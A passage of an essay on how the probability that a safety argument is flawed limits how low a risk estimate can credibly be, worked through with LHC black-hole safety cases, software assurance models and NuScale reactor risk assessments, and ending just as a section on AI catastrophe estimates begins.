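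The physicists had some reason to avoid numbers, since at Brookhaven the public had read upper limits as estimates. But their wording also grew stronger from one document to the next, as Johnson shows, although this did not make the argument itself more likely to be sound. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever", the safety group wrote of "no conceivable danger", and CERN's Scientific Policy Committee called the result "proof".

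### What a court could judge

In 2008 a federal court in Hawaii dismissed a lawsuit against the LHC for lack of jurisdiction, so it never ruled on the danger. A judge who did reach that question would have trouble finding a neutral expert, because half the world's particle physicists, according to CERN, go there for their research. In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson proposes that courts, which can't settle the physics, should judge how far to trust the people and the reasoning behind a safety assessment.

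He suggests looking for four sources of error: unsettled theory, mistakes in the scientific work, group pressure or wishful thinking, and self-interest. A judge could order CERN to hand over documents and could question witnesses about who had doubts and when. He points out that the LHC safety case relied on observations of eight white dwarfs, five of them from a single 2007 paper. The astronomers who made those observations had no reason to expect that anyone would use them to decide whether an experiment was safe.

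In his later paper, Johnson adds that simple arguments leave less room for bias than complicated ones. He also suggests comparing what scientists say about their own experiment with what they say about other risks. The physicist Lisa Randall called the danger from LHC black holes "essentially nonexistent", but when writing about the financial crisis, she said that experts can be shortsighted and have conflicts of interest. She said she didn't quite know how to resolve the tension between these views.

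CERN's theorists had an obvious interest in the outcome, and Giddings was expecting a visiting position there when he worked on the paper. Johnson says all five members of the safety group came from CERN's theory division, but the group's report places one of them, Igor Tkachev, at an institute in Moscow. Johnson's best evidence for human error is an engineering failure. In 2007 one of the LHC's magnet units burst during a test because its American builders had overlooked a simple balance of forces, which four design reviews had also missed. The failure shows that repeated expert review can miss an elementary mistake, although this mistake wasn't in a safety argument.

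The history of changing safety arguments is weaker evidence than he suggests. He lists the 2003 argument from evaporation as abandoned, but CERN's physicists still put it first in 2008 and added further arguments in case it failed. He also uses error rates from other fields as a guide to the reliability of the LHC assessment. One of these, the 11% error rate for statistical results, consists mostly of harmless slips.

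Johnson's method is a sensible way to assess the error probability, and courts are used to judging witnesses. But a judge would still need some view of the residual probability and a limit on acceptable risk. Johnson cites a 1946 case about coal mining under a railway, in which an American appeals court refused to "gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that sets the limit at zero, which no experiment could meet.

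### What quiet years show

The LHC has run since 2010, apart from long shutdowns, without destroying the Earth. If such a disaster had a constant yearly rate λ, the chance of n years without one would be e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. So n such years rule out only rates above about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Sixteen years give a limit of 0.19 a year, or nearly one disaster every five years. Bringing the limit down to 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ a year would take 20 million years.

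Even that overstates what the record shows, because survivor bias weakens this evidence too. The early years are also weaker evidence about the LHC's present risk, because its collisions reached only 8 TeV in the first run and 13 TeV from 2015. According to the 2008 calculations, even a fast-growing black hole would take thousands of years or more to consume the Earth, so people today might not know if the LHC had made one in its first week.

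The same rule explains why physicists prefer evidence from natural collisions. If cosmic rays have produced the equivalent of 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth without harm, the risk per programme is below about 3 × 10⁻⁵, which still allows nearly 200,000 expected deaths. Including the equivalent of a billion programmes on the Sun lowers the limit to 3 × 10⁻⁹, or about 20 expected deaths. These limits apply only to dangers that don't depend on how fast the products of a collision are moving.

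The LHC's collisions have been more informative about the risk than the Earth's survival. Physicists have searched the collision data for energy that seems to vanish into extra dimensions. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, report that these searches put the energy at which gravity becomes strong above 3.5 TeV. For two extra dimensions, they assume that a black hole needs at least five times that energy, or 17.5 TeV, which is more than the LHC can supply. The threshold is approximate and applies to a particular kind of theory, but the result lowers the residual probability for black holes in a way that sixteen years without a catastrophe can't.

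### A collider seven times as powerful

That reassurance would not carry over to a stronger machine. CERN's proposed successor to the LHC, the Future Circular Collider, could reach 100 TeV. The energy a cosmic ray needs to match a collider rises with the square of the collision energy, so matching the new machine would take about 50 times as much energy as matching the LHC, and such cosmic rays are much rarer. Peskin warned in 2008 that there is little experience of natural collisions above 100 TeV, and that physicists would have to explain to the public why stronger accelerators are safe.

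Sokolov and Pshirkov, who worked at Russian institutes, examined the proposed 100 TeV machine. They assumed that black holes don't evaporate and focused on the case of two extra dimensions, in which black holes would grow quickly. They ruled out stable charged black holes. For neutral ones they again used evidence from dense stars, but it is harder to use at higher energies. White dwarfs can't stop the most energetic black holes. Neutron stars can stop practically all of them, but their magnetic fields drain energy from cosmic rays before the rays reach the surface. They therefore also considered other ways nature might make black holes.

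Sokolov and Pshirkov also found a weakness in the LHC analysis. Giddings and Mangano had estimated how many black holes the Earth would trap by assuming that every black hole had the smallest possible mass. For the 100 TeV collider, this assumption gives only 50 to 70% of the number that Sokolov and Pshirkov calculate. The mistake doesn't undermine the LHC's safety case, because Giddings and Mangano had assumed that the Earth would trap some black holes and based their conclusion on what would happen next.

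## How a second argument lowers the floor

A reader who doubts one safety argument can ask for another that reaches the same conclusion by a different route. As long as either argument is sound, the reassurance holds, so the floor comes only from cases in which both fail. With A₁ and A₂ for the two arguments,

P(X) ≥ P(X|¬A₁,¬A₂) P(¬A₁,¬A₂).

Ord and colleagues accept that the chance of a flaw never reaches zero, but they say a second argument can make it much smaller. This is their answer to the complaint that their reasoning is hopeless because any argument might be flawed.

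Suppose each argument has an error probability of 10⁻³. If they are independent, so that a flaw in one doesn't make a flaw in the other more likely, the probability that both fail is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or one in a million. Now suppose they share a tenth of their flaws, perhaps because both use the same measurement. The probability that a shared flaw makes both fail is then 10⁻⁴. Separate flaws add only (9 × 10⁻⁴)², which is less than one in a million, so the total probability that both fail is about one in 10,000. The table shows the effect on the floor if the residual probability is 10⁻³.

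| Share of flaws in common | Chance that both arguments fail | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10% | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ |
| All | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |

A third argument that shared the same tenth with the first two would barely help, because the common flaw would ruin all three. The residual probability may also rise as analysts add arguments, because if both of the first two fail, the evidence used in the second is no longer a separate reason to expect safety.

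### Where shared flaws come from

Two arguments may rely on the same theory, as the first two of the three defences against black holes at the Large Hadron Collider partly do. They may also share data. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the cosmic ray argument using one factor from the Brookhaven report, so a mistake in that factor would have affected both the report and the repaired argument. If the same experts write both arguments, the same gaps in their knowledge affect each.

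Two teams can also want the same result. Ord and colleagues warn of expectation bias, the tendency to reach the desired answer instead of the correct one. They think it likely in risk assessment, where supporters of an experiment hope to find that it is safe and opponents that it is dangerous. If both teams want the experiment to go ahead, each may stop looking for mistakes once it gets a reassuring answer, even if the teams never talk to each other.

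A flaw in one argument is a reason to suspect the other, even when the two have no obvious link. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) gives the example of engineers who learn that their tests did not represent real use. The engineers might then wonder whether they had also misunderstood what the system was supposed to do. The paper adds that physicists were overconfident about physical constants even though they checked one another's work.

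### Safety arguments with two legs

Safety engineers have studied this problem in detail for software. They call an argument "multi-legged" when each leg supports the same claim in a different way. For example, a British defence standard suggested using logical proof for one leg and statistical testing for another.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a probability model of such a case. The claim is that a safety system fails less than once in every 1,000 times it has to act. In the testing leg, engineers see no failures in 4,602 tests. This leg is unreliable if the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each output is correct, misses failures. In the other leg, engineers prove that the program matches its specification, the formal description of what it should do. The proof gives little support for the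 claim if the specification is wrong. The two flaws probably tend to occur together, since people who misunderstand the system may get both the specification and the oracle wrong.

In one example, either argument alone leaves a 12% chance that the claim is false, and the two together leave 4.5%. Multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent would give 1.4%, which overstates how much the second argument helps.

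Even the 4.5% is too optimistic. Littlewood and Wright describe the two flaws in this example as positively linked, but the link is negative in the probabilities they list. The oracle is wrong in 29% of cases when the specification is wrong and in 62% when the specification is right. With a positive link of the same strength, their formula gives a doubt of about 9%. In another of their examples, where the link is positive, adding the proof to the tests reduces the doubt only from 7.4% to 6.2%.

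A second argument can even lower confidence. In one case, testing alone gave 99.96% confidence in the claim, and adding a successful proof reduced it to 96.7%. The model assumed that a proof against a wrong specification always succeeds, while the program had only about a 1% chance of being perfect if the specification was right. A successful proof was therefore evidence that the specification was wrong, and it raised the probability of that from 0.04% to 3.7%. Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts would hold such beliefs, and their numbers come from a model rather than from actual systems. But the reasoning applies to any analysis whose result is better than a sound analysis was likely to give.

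### Doubt about independence

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) offer simpler rules in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. Suppose testing leaves a 5% doubt about a program and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, leaves 10%. If the two are independent, the combined doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. If nobody can justify independence, a cautious engineer should claim only the confidence from the better argument, which leaves the doubt at 5%.

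For an engineer who is 90% sure that the arguments are independent, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get a confidence of about 89.5%. This is too pessimistic, because testing alone gave 95%. Their calculation treats the whole claim as false if independence fails, although the better argument would still stand by their own rule. Allowing for that gives a doubt of at most

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.95%.

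When the chances of error are small, even a slight doubt about whether two arguments are independent can greatly raise the chance that both fail. Suppose each argument has a 10⁻³ chance of error, and a reader is 99% sure that they are independent. In the remaining 1% of cases, a flaw in one might always come with a flaw in the other. The chance that both fail is then up to 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻³, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is 11 times what it would be if the arguments were known to be independent.

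### The conservative bound

Engineers who can't estimate the residual probability sometimes allow for doubt with a safety margin. If they are 99% confident that a component's failure probability is below 10⁻⁵, they might claim only that it is below 10⁻³ and treat that as certain. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) works out when such a margin is large enough. According to the paper, people seem to have reasoned similarly about the protection software of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s.

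Suppose an expert is 1 − x confident that the failure probability is at most y, and says nothing more. The chance that the component fails the next time it has to act is the average of all the failure probabilities the expert considers possible, weighted by how likely each one is. To be safe, take the largest average that fits what the expert has said:

1. The expert gives a weight of 1 − x to values of y or less. The worst of these is y itself, which contributes y(1 − x).
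2. The remaining weight, x, belongs to values above y. The worst of these is 1, certain failure, which contributes x.

Adding the two gives

P(failure) ≤ y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy.

This is Ord and colleagues' equation with y as the reported probability, x as the error probability and a residual probability of 1. The floor is then x. In the example above, x is 0.01 and y is 10⁻⁵, so the bound is just over 0.01, about ten times the target of 10⁻³, even though the expert's margin seemed generous. To support 10⁻³ with a claim of 10⁻⁴, the expert would need 99.91% confidence in the claim.

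Bishop and colleagues consider the bound too conservative to be useful in practice when it relies on prior belief alone. It assumes that a component that misses its target fails every time, which a single success disproves. A component with a high failure probability would almost certainly fail at least once in n attempts. After n successes in a row, the worst remaining possibility is therefore a failure probability of about 1/(n + 1), which is low enough for the component to have avoided failure so far but high enough to affect the bound. The expert's doubt then adds only about x/(2.7n) to the bound once n is large. The table shows their results for an expert who is 99% confident that the failure probability is at most 0.0005.

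| Successes without a failure | Upper limit on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0105 |
| 1 | 0.0030 |
| 10 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.00057 |
| 1,000 | 0.00050 |

These figures hold only if the tests represent real use and the engineers notice every failure. The limit never falls below 0.0005, however long the record, because the expert has given no reason to expect anything better. An expert who also gives a 90% chance that the software has no faults can reach a limit of about 0.00003 after 1,000 successes.

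Nobody can collect a comparable record for a machine that might destroy the Earth, so the case against a residual probability of 1 needs other support. A flaw in the proof that a collider is safe doesn't make the collider deadly, so 1 is too pessimistic, though that alone doesn't justify any particular lower number. Assuming the worst is more reasonable for a safety system, because a single bug can make it fail whenever it has to act, and a regulator who knows nothing else about the system has some reason to assume that it will.

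### What the other remedies change

Ord and colleagues recommend several further ways to avoid flawed arguments and write that these could often cut the probability of error "by several orders of magnitude". They give no measurements to support this.

They consider replication the most effective. Independently repeating a calculation mainly raises P(C), the chance that the calculations are correct. But people who start from the same equations will reproduce any mistake in the model. To guard against that, they need to build their own model, preferably from a different theory, which amounts to writing a second argument. Under the British nuclear safety principles that Bishop and colleagues quote, a team independent of the supplier should check the finished safety software, preferably by diverse methods.

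Checkers would have to be very good to reduce the error probability by several orders of magnitude. The language-model checker that Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues tested on AI papers caught 60% of the mistakes they had planted. If an argument has a 1% chance of a flaw, and a checker that catches 60% of flaws finds none, the chance of a flaw falls only to about 0.4%. Cutting it a thousandfold would take eight such checkers, and only if their misses were independent. Adding checkers won't help with a kind of mistake they all overlook.

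Analysts can also test a model on smaller and more common accidents. For example, a model of asteroid impacts also predicts how often small asteroids hit the Earth, and astronomers can compare that prediction with the record. A good match raises P(T) and P(M|T), the chances that the theory and the model are adequate. The test is useful only if small and large accidents happen in the same way, and it isn't available for the risk that a collider destroys the planet, because there is no smaller version of that accident to check.

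Opposing teams are a remedy when analysts all want the same result. In 2000, Kent proposed that one team argue for safety while another looks for flaws in the argument. Ord and colleagues suggest that a "blue" team try to assess the risk objectively and a "red" team try to demonstrate a danger, with each repeatedly criticizing the other's work. A red team can lower the error probability by exposing mistakes. It also has to work out what would happen if an assumption failed, which directly informs the estimate of the residual probability.

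In his paper on the Brookhaven collider, Kent acted as the second team. Besides the decaying strangelets that the supernova argument had missed, he described two other ways it could fail. A strangelet might turn into something harmless as it absorbed hydrogen in space, yet grow when it met the heavier nuclei on Earth. Or the recoil from its own decays might speed it up until it broke apart in a collision, long before it could become part of a star. In either case, a normal number of supernovae would be weak evidence about the danger on Earth. His paper shows that one determined critic can find gaps that two groups of specialists had left, but it doesn't show how often red teams find flaws. Each gap was a reason to trust the safety case less until someone closed it. An argument deserves more trust only after its authors repair it, or after a capable red team has searched hard and found nothing.

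Machine-checked proof, in which a computer verifies every logical step, can bring P(C) close to 1, but it doesn't make the theory or the model more likely to be correct. In the earlier illustration, where the model was the weakest factor, perfect calculations would reduce the error probability only from 1.6% to 1.1%. Machine checking would not have corrected the predicted yield of Castle Bravo, because the mistake was in the model.

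Software engineers have found the same limit. Proving that a program matches its specification establishes the program's safety only if the specification captures what the engineers need. Bloomfield and Littlewood report that attempts to use such proofs to claim perfection have largely failed. Intensive checking is also expensive and imperfect. They cite a NASA figure of more than $1,000 per line for producing and checking the Space Shuttle's software, which still contained many faults.

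### Why the floor never reaches zero

No argument can fully account for the chance that it is wrong, and neither can a case built from two arguments. Such a case includes a claim that the two are independent, and that claim may be wrong in ways that neither argument reveals.

Ord and colleagues accept a floor if it is small enough for the stakes. Suppose, as in the Large Hadron Collider example, that 6.5 billion lives are at risk and the limit is 1,000 expected deaths. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if both arguments for safety are wrong. Two independent arguments that each have an error probability of 10⁻³ then leave 650 expected deaths, which is within the limit. If the arguments share a tenth of their flaws, the figure rises to about 65,000, which is well above it.

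## Reactor accident estimates

Nuclear engineers also publish very small accident probabilities, but unlike collider physicists, they have a record of real accidents. Several power reactors have melted down, and people survived to record the meltdowns. A reader who doubts a reactor analysis can therefore use this record to roughly estimate the residual probability instead of guessing.

The usual measure of reactor accident risk is the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year in which the core is severely damaged. Engineers estimate it with a probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or a loss of power, and estimate how often each occurs. For each event they draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system or an operator can succeed or fail. Fault trees, which trace a system's failure back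 to its valves, pumps and power supplies, give the probability at each branch. Suppose a pipe leaks once in 1,000 years, the emergency cooling then fails once in 10,000 times, and the backup pump fails once in 100. Multiplying along this path gives 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁹ a year. Adding the frequencies of all the paths that end in a damaged core gives the core damage frequency.

Each of the three rates in this example is at least one in 10,000, and engineers could check them against experience. Nobody can check their product, one in a billion, that way, so trusting it means assuming that the list of paths is complete and that the analysts multiplied the right numbers.

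### One accident in three billion years

NuScale Power, an American company, designed a small reactor module that sits in a steel containment vessel in a large pool of water, with up to 12 modules in a plant. The company estimated a core damage frequency of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per module per year of operation, or about one accident in three billion years. That is about 330,000 times lower than the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) goal of less than 10⁻⁴ a year.

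The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of outside experts, reviewed the estimate. In *NuScale Areas of Focus* (2020), a letter to the NRC's staff, the committee agreed that the figures suggested large safety margins, but wrote that these "cannot be substantiated at this time". It cited recently discovered design problems, omissions and uncertainties, and added that the uncertainties are larger for such low values than for operating plants.

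People usually describe 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ as the figure for internal events, meaning faults inside the plant, at full power, but the committee's letter gives it without that label. The label matters because accidents in which a crane drops a module while moving it for refuelling dominate the total core damage frequency, according to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Severe Accident Evaluation*, the NRC staff's 2020 review of the design. If the usual description is right, the figure leaves out these accidents and the total is more than twice as large. The total also excludes earthquakes, because NuScale estimated how much shaking the plant could withstand but not how often earthquakes would cause core damage.

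### What the number takes for granted

The estimate holds only if the list of initiating events is complete enough. NuScale's engineers grouped the possible internal events into 11 types, and the NRC staff were reasonably confident that the list omitted nothing important. But later in the event trees, the staff found that NuScale had left out the possible failure of the device that keeps the emergency cooling valves from opening by accident at high pressure. They called this a "completeness issue" but accepted it, partly because the valves' reliability was already so uncertain. ACRS was less worried because the main valve had opened in tests even with the device jammed.

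The estimate also depends on how often parts fail together. Each module has five emergency valves, three to let steam out of the reactor vessel and two to let water back in, and cooling works if at least one of each kind opens. The valves sit in hot water containing boric acid, and the committee wanted NuScale to test whether corrosion or deposits could disable them over time. For example, if each valve failed once in 1,000 attempts, and one failure in 20 had a cause that disabled both valves that let water back in, those two would fail together about 50 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

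NuScale allowed for such common-cause failures, and its risk estimates still met the NRC's goals when it raised the probabilities of these failures to a deliberately pessimistic 0.2%. But about 73% of the core damage scenarios at full power resulted from one or more emergency valves not opening as intended. The valves were a new design with no operating history, so NuScale had to estimate their failure rates from other equipment and a model of their parts.

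A third assumption is that the plant will match the drawings. No module existed when the NRC reviewed the design, and NuScale had not yet settled the cable routes, control room layout or operating procedures. A company that wants to build a plant has to confirm the assumptions later.

The last assumption concerns how operators behave. When NuScale assumed that operators would fail at every action in the model, the core damage frequency rose about a hundredfold but stayed thousands of times below the goal. That test covers only the actions in the model, and operators can also cause an accident by doing something harmful, such as lifting a module too high or too fast. The NRC staff found that such errors, along with failed instruments, accounted for most of the calculated chance of dropping a module, but the committee noted that NuScale's safety report did not discuss them.

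NuScale published an uncertainty range with its estimate. The NRC staff pointed out that the range covered uncertainty in the input values but not in the model, so the true uncertainty could be larger.

### The accident that nobody had included

The most serious omission concerned boron, which reactor operators dissolve in the cooling water to absorb neutrons and restrain the chain reaction. In some accidents, water in a NuScale module would boil and leave its boron behind, and the steam would condense into nearly pure water in the space around the core. If this water flowed into the core, the chain reaction could surge and damage the fuel. ACRS raised the problem in 2020 and found that NuScale's risk assessment did not include these accidents. The committee said it could not judge the design's safety until the company resolved the problem.

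NuScale added holes to the pipe-like riser above the core so that the water would mix, and changed the conditions that trigger the emergency valves. The NRC staff then examined a small leak in which the control rods also fail. Under pessimistic assumptions, the power surge would deposit about 120 calories per gram of fuel, below the damage threshold of 230. The staff concluded that core damage from this cause was unlikely, but acknowledged uncertainty in the calculations. *Report by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, the committee's final report on the design, still listed an updated risk assessment among the unfinished items.

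Five years later the committee reviewed the US460, a more powerful version of the module. According to ACRS's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale US460 Small Modular Reactor* (2025), further holes and baskets of boron in the containment vessel had solved the dilution problem. Extensive tests had also settled the committee's doubts about whether the valves would open. The core damage frequency had risen slightly, but the committee agreed that the design met the NRC's goals "with significant margin".

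This history supports a high error probability. An expert panel that included outsiders had reviewed the first risk assessment for quality and completeness, and the assessment still left out a possible route to core damage. The omission provides less evidence about the residual probability. The later estimate stayed low, but it came after NuScale changed the design, so nobody knows how often the original design would have suffered this accident. The review process also worked as intended, because the committee found the problem before anyone built a plant. Readers therefore have more reason to trust the 2025 figures than the 2019 figures, but the increase in trust should be less than 330,000-fold.

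### A floor taken from past accidents

Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 5% chance that the analysis is materially wrong, and that if it is wrong the module damages its core at a fallback rate of 10⁻⁴ a year. The floor is then

0.05 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year.

This is about 17,000 times NuScale's figure. The reported frequency makes up less than one part in 10,000 of the reader's overall estimate. The calculation uses expected accidents per year instead of probabilities, but the two are nearly equal when accidents are this rare.

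The fallback rate comes from the accident record of the world's commercial reactors, which have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. It counts three accidents that damaged cores, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Wahlgren (2014), a NuScale engineer, named the first and third in a talk about the risk of accidents after shutdown. Three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years is a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, and counting Fukushima's three melted cores separately gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. Including partial meltdowns in some early reactors would raise the rate further.

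If reactor accidents happen independently at a constant rate, three accidents give a 95% confidence interval of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁴ a year, a factor of about 14. This range is much narrower than that for the Large Hadron Collider, where plausible residual probabilities differed by a factor of 100,000 or more. Survivor bias is also not a problem for the reactor estimate.

The table shows how the floor changes with both inputs. The number in brackets is the multiple of NuScale's claim.

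| Chance that the analysis is wrong | Fallback rate 10⁻⁶ a year | Fallback rate 10⁻⁵ a year | Fallback rate 10⁻⁴ a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10⁻⁸ (33) | 10⁻⁷ (330) | 10⁻⁶ (3,300) |
| 5% | 5 × 10⁻⁸ (170) | 5 × 10⁻⁷ (1,700) | 5 × 10⁻⁶ (17,000) |
| 20% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ (670) | 2 × 10⁻⁶ (6,700) | 2 × 10⁻⁵ (67,000) |

Every value in the table is well below the NRC's core damage goal of 10⁻⁴. Even a reader who completely distrusts the 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ estimate can conclude that the module meets that goal, as long as the fallback rate is no higher than 10⁻⁴.

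The goal for large releases of radiation is harder to meet. The NRC wants these to happen less than once in a million years, and NuScale claimed a rate of 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ a year. Two of the three accidents in the record, Chernobyl and Fukushima, released large amounts of radiation, which gives a fallback rate of about 10⁻⁴ a year. With a 5% chance of error, the floor is again 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year, five times the goal. NuScale can reasonably reply that its module contains far less radioactive material than a large reactor and that the pool would trap much of what escaped. This supports a lower fallback rate, but that rate would have to be below 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year to meet the goal.

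If the analysis is wrong, it is wrong for every module built to the same design. If 100 modules each run for 60 years, NuScale's figure implies a chance of about one in 560,000 that at least one suffers core damage. The illustrative numbers include a 5% chance that the true rate is 10⁻⁴ per module-year, which would give the fleet a 45% chance of at least one accident. The overall chance is therefore about 2.3%. Even after 6,000 module-years without an accident, the chance that the analysis was wrong would fall only from 5% to 2.8%.

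### Whether a new design deserves the old rate

NuScale's supporters can object that its module has little in common with the reactors in the accident record. It needs no pumps or electricity to cool the core in an emergency, and the pool can absorb the heat of 12 modules for more than 30 days. At Fukushima, the cores melted after the plant lost power for its cooling systems. The NRC staff agreed that the low estimate reflects work to remove causes of core damage found in earlier designs.

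This is a good reason to lower the fallback rate, because most flaws in the analysis would leave the pool and the passive cooling in place. To get from 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁴, a mistake would have to raise the accident rate 330,000 times, whereas even the failure of every operator action in the model raises it only about 100 times. Suppose then that four-fifths of the serious mistakes would raise the rate only to 10⁻⁷, and the rest would raise it to 10⁻⁴. With a 5% chance of a serious mistake, the floor is

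0.04 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁶ a year.

This lower limit is a fifth of the original one but still 3,300 times the claimed probability, and nearly all of it comes from the worst mistakes. The objection holds only if those mistakes can be ruled out, and the passive cooling alone is not enough to do that. For example, the boron problem arose from the way the passive system boils and condenses water.

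New designs also lack the operating experience of older reactors, whose operators have had decades to discover which parts wear out and which procedures confuse people. In *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the ACRS noted that some NRC requirements grew out of the known weaknesses of large water-cooled reactors and may not be sufficient for advanced reactors with new coolants and passive systems.

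The historical rate might even be too low, because it averages over all reactors, while the equation requires the rate among reactors whose safety analysis is wrong. If a fifth of past reactors had serious flaws that their designers missed, and all the accidents happened at those reactors, the rate among them was five times the average. Many older plants had no probabilistic risk assessment when they started, so we can't tell from the record how large this effect is. A fallback rate of 10⁻⁴ is a defensible middle value for a new water-cooled reactor, and someone impressed by the passive cooling could reasonably use 10⁻⁵. At a 5% chance of error, the lower limit falls below NuScale's claim only if the fallback rate is below 6 × 10⁻⁹. Justifying a rate that low would take an argument almost as strong as the one in doubt.

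### How regulators allow for what is missing

Reactor regulators call much of this problem completeness uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the analysis has left out ways in which an accident can happen. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the NRC, lists it alongside parameter uncertainty and model uncertainty, which risk analysts in other fields also use. An earlier NRC draft gave as examples phenomena that nobody has recognized and known factors that analysts have no agreed method for including.

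Analysts can estimate the largest plausible effect of a known omission and check whether it would change the decision, but they can't do this for an accident they haven't thought of. For completeness uncertainty, Drouin and colleagues therefore also recommend monitoring the plant, feeding back what operators learn, and correcting problems as they appear. This is sensible for a machine that shows warning signs before it fails, and even after a core damage accident, operators of other reactors can learn from what happened.

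The NRC also insists on defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, so that safety never depends on a single layer. For instance, engineers add a containment vessel even if they calculate that the core will almost never melt. The NRC has said since 1995 that risk assessment should support this tradition, not replace it. The extra layers lower the residual probability in the equation because they can still work when the analysis of the other layers is wrong.

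Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) addresses failures with a common cause more directly. Its guidance for inspectors links the risk of such failures to redundancy (spare equipment), diversity (equipment of different kinds) and segregation (keeping equipment apart). Its safety assessment principles are also known for capping the reliability that a company can normally claim for a system whose parts might all fail together. The cap is usually quoted as one failure in 100,000 demands. ONR is now consulting on a new edition of the principles, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026).

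Suppose a cooling system has two identical halves, each of which fails once in 10,000 demands. Multiplying their failure probabilities gives 10⁻⁸, but under the cap the company could claim only 10⁻⁵. If the plant needs the system once a century, the accident frequency is then 10⁻⁷ a year instead of 10⁻¹⁰. To reach NuScale's figure with one capped system, the plant would have to need it less than once in 33,000 years. Otherwise the designers would have to add a second system of a different kind and argue that the two won't fail together. The cap therefore sets a lower limit on the system's claimed failure probability, which engineers can't reduce by adding more copies of the same part. The exact limit is a judgement, but it is far less demanding than the conservative bound for safety software, which assumes that a system that might be faulty will always fail.

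Under a rule the NRC proposed in July 2026, companies would not normally have to analyse an initiating event that happens less than once in a million reactor-years, though they would have to allow for uncertainty in that frequency. ACRS considers this approach viable. But the threshold applies to each event separately, so a hundred neglected events just below it could together start an accident sequence almost once in 10,000 reactor-years, although few of those sequences would end in core damage. ACRS also suggested that advanced reactors may need a separate assessment of their defence in depth, because complying with rules written for older plants doesn't guarantee it.

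The same proposal would let operators approve certain changes to their own plants if the changes added less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year to the core damage frequency. This allowance is about 1,700 times NuScale's entire claimed frequency, so differences on the scale of 10⁻¹⁰ would be irrelevant to the decision.

### Several teams, one plant

In the 1980s, the European Commission's research centre at Ispra, Italy, ran benchmark exercises in which several teams assessed the same plant's safety systems, to see how much the estimates depended on the analyst. The teams' estimates often differed by a factor of ten or more, and they especially disagreed about human actions and common-cause failures.

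If two estimates differ by a factor of ten, at least one must be wrong by a factor of three or more. Such errors are therefore common, but they would raise NuScale's figure only from 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ to perhaps 3 × 10⁻⁹, still far below any floor in the last column of the table. The exercises are better evidence of how much teams disagree about known accidents than of what accidents they leave out, because the organizers chose the system and told every team what to analyse.

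### Ranking weaknesses

Engineers use risk assessments mainly to find and fix the weakest points of a design, and they reply to these criticisms that they never meant the number to be taken at face value. EDF Energy's *Level 1 PSA*, the study for the UK version of a large French-designed reactor, describes how engineers used such analyses during design to improve and balance the plant's systems. In *NuScale Area of Focus* (2020), a reply to the advisory committee, NRC staff agreed that the main purpose of risk assessment at the design stage is to find vulnerabilities and remove causes of accidents known from older plants.

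A risk analysis can rank accident sequences usefully even when its estimate of the total risk is badly wrong. If an analyst has underestimated every failure rate by a factor of ten, the worst sequence will probably still rank near the top. NuScale's redesign shows how such a ranking can help. Pipe breaks outside the containment vessel had been the main contributors to large releases in the first design, so for the US460 the company added devices that limit how fast water can escape through them. ACRS described the remaining frequency of large releases as negligible.

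But an omission can also change the ranking. An accident that is missing from the model has no rank, and the boron problem was missing until 2020. That year ACRS warned that NuScale's tests of its assumptions might be hiding the importance of a backup system that could add water and boron if the new valves performed worse than expected. The staff also used the assessment for more than ranking. The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Severe Accident Evaluation* for the US460 lists comparison with the numerical goals among the purposes of the review, and that comparison depends on the size of the number. A regulator can defend the comparison for core damage because the goal is so far above the claimed frequency that a floor of 5 × 10⁻⁶ would still fall below it. But the claim could not support a statement that the module will damage its core only once in three billion years.

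## Very low estimates of AI catastrophe

NuScale's engineers estimated one damaged core in three billion years by multiplying rates along event trees, so critics could check each branch. People who consider an AI catastrophe almost impossible rarely offer such a calculation. Most rely on a general argument, such as that nobody will build an AI system more capable than people for a very long time, or that humans live in too many places for anything to kill them all. AI developers also imply a low probability when they claim that a system is safe enough to release. They usually support this claim with tests and an argument in separate steps, but seldom attach a number to it.

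### The lowest figures

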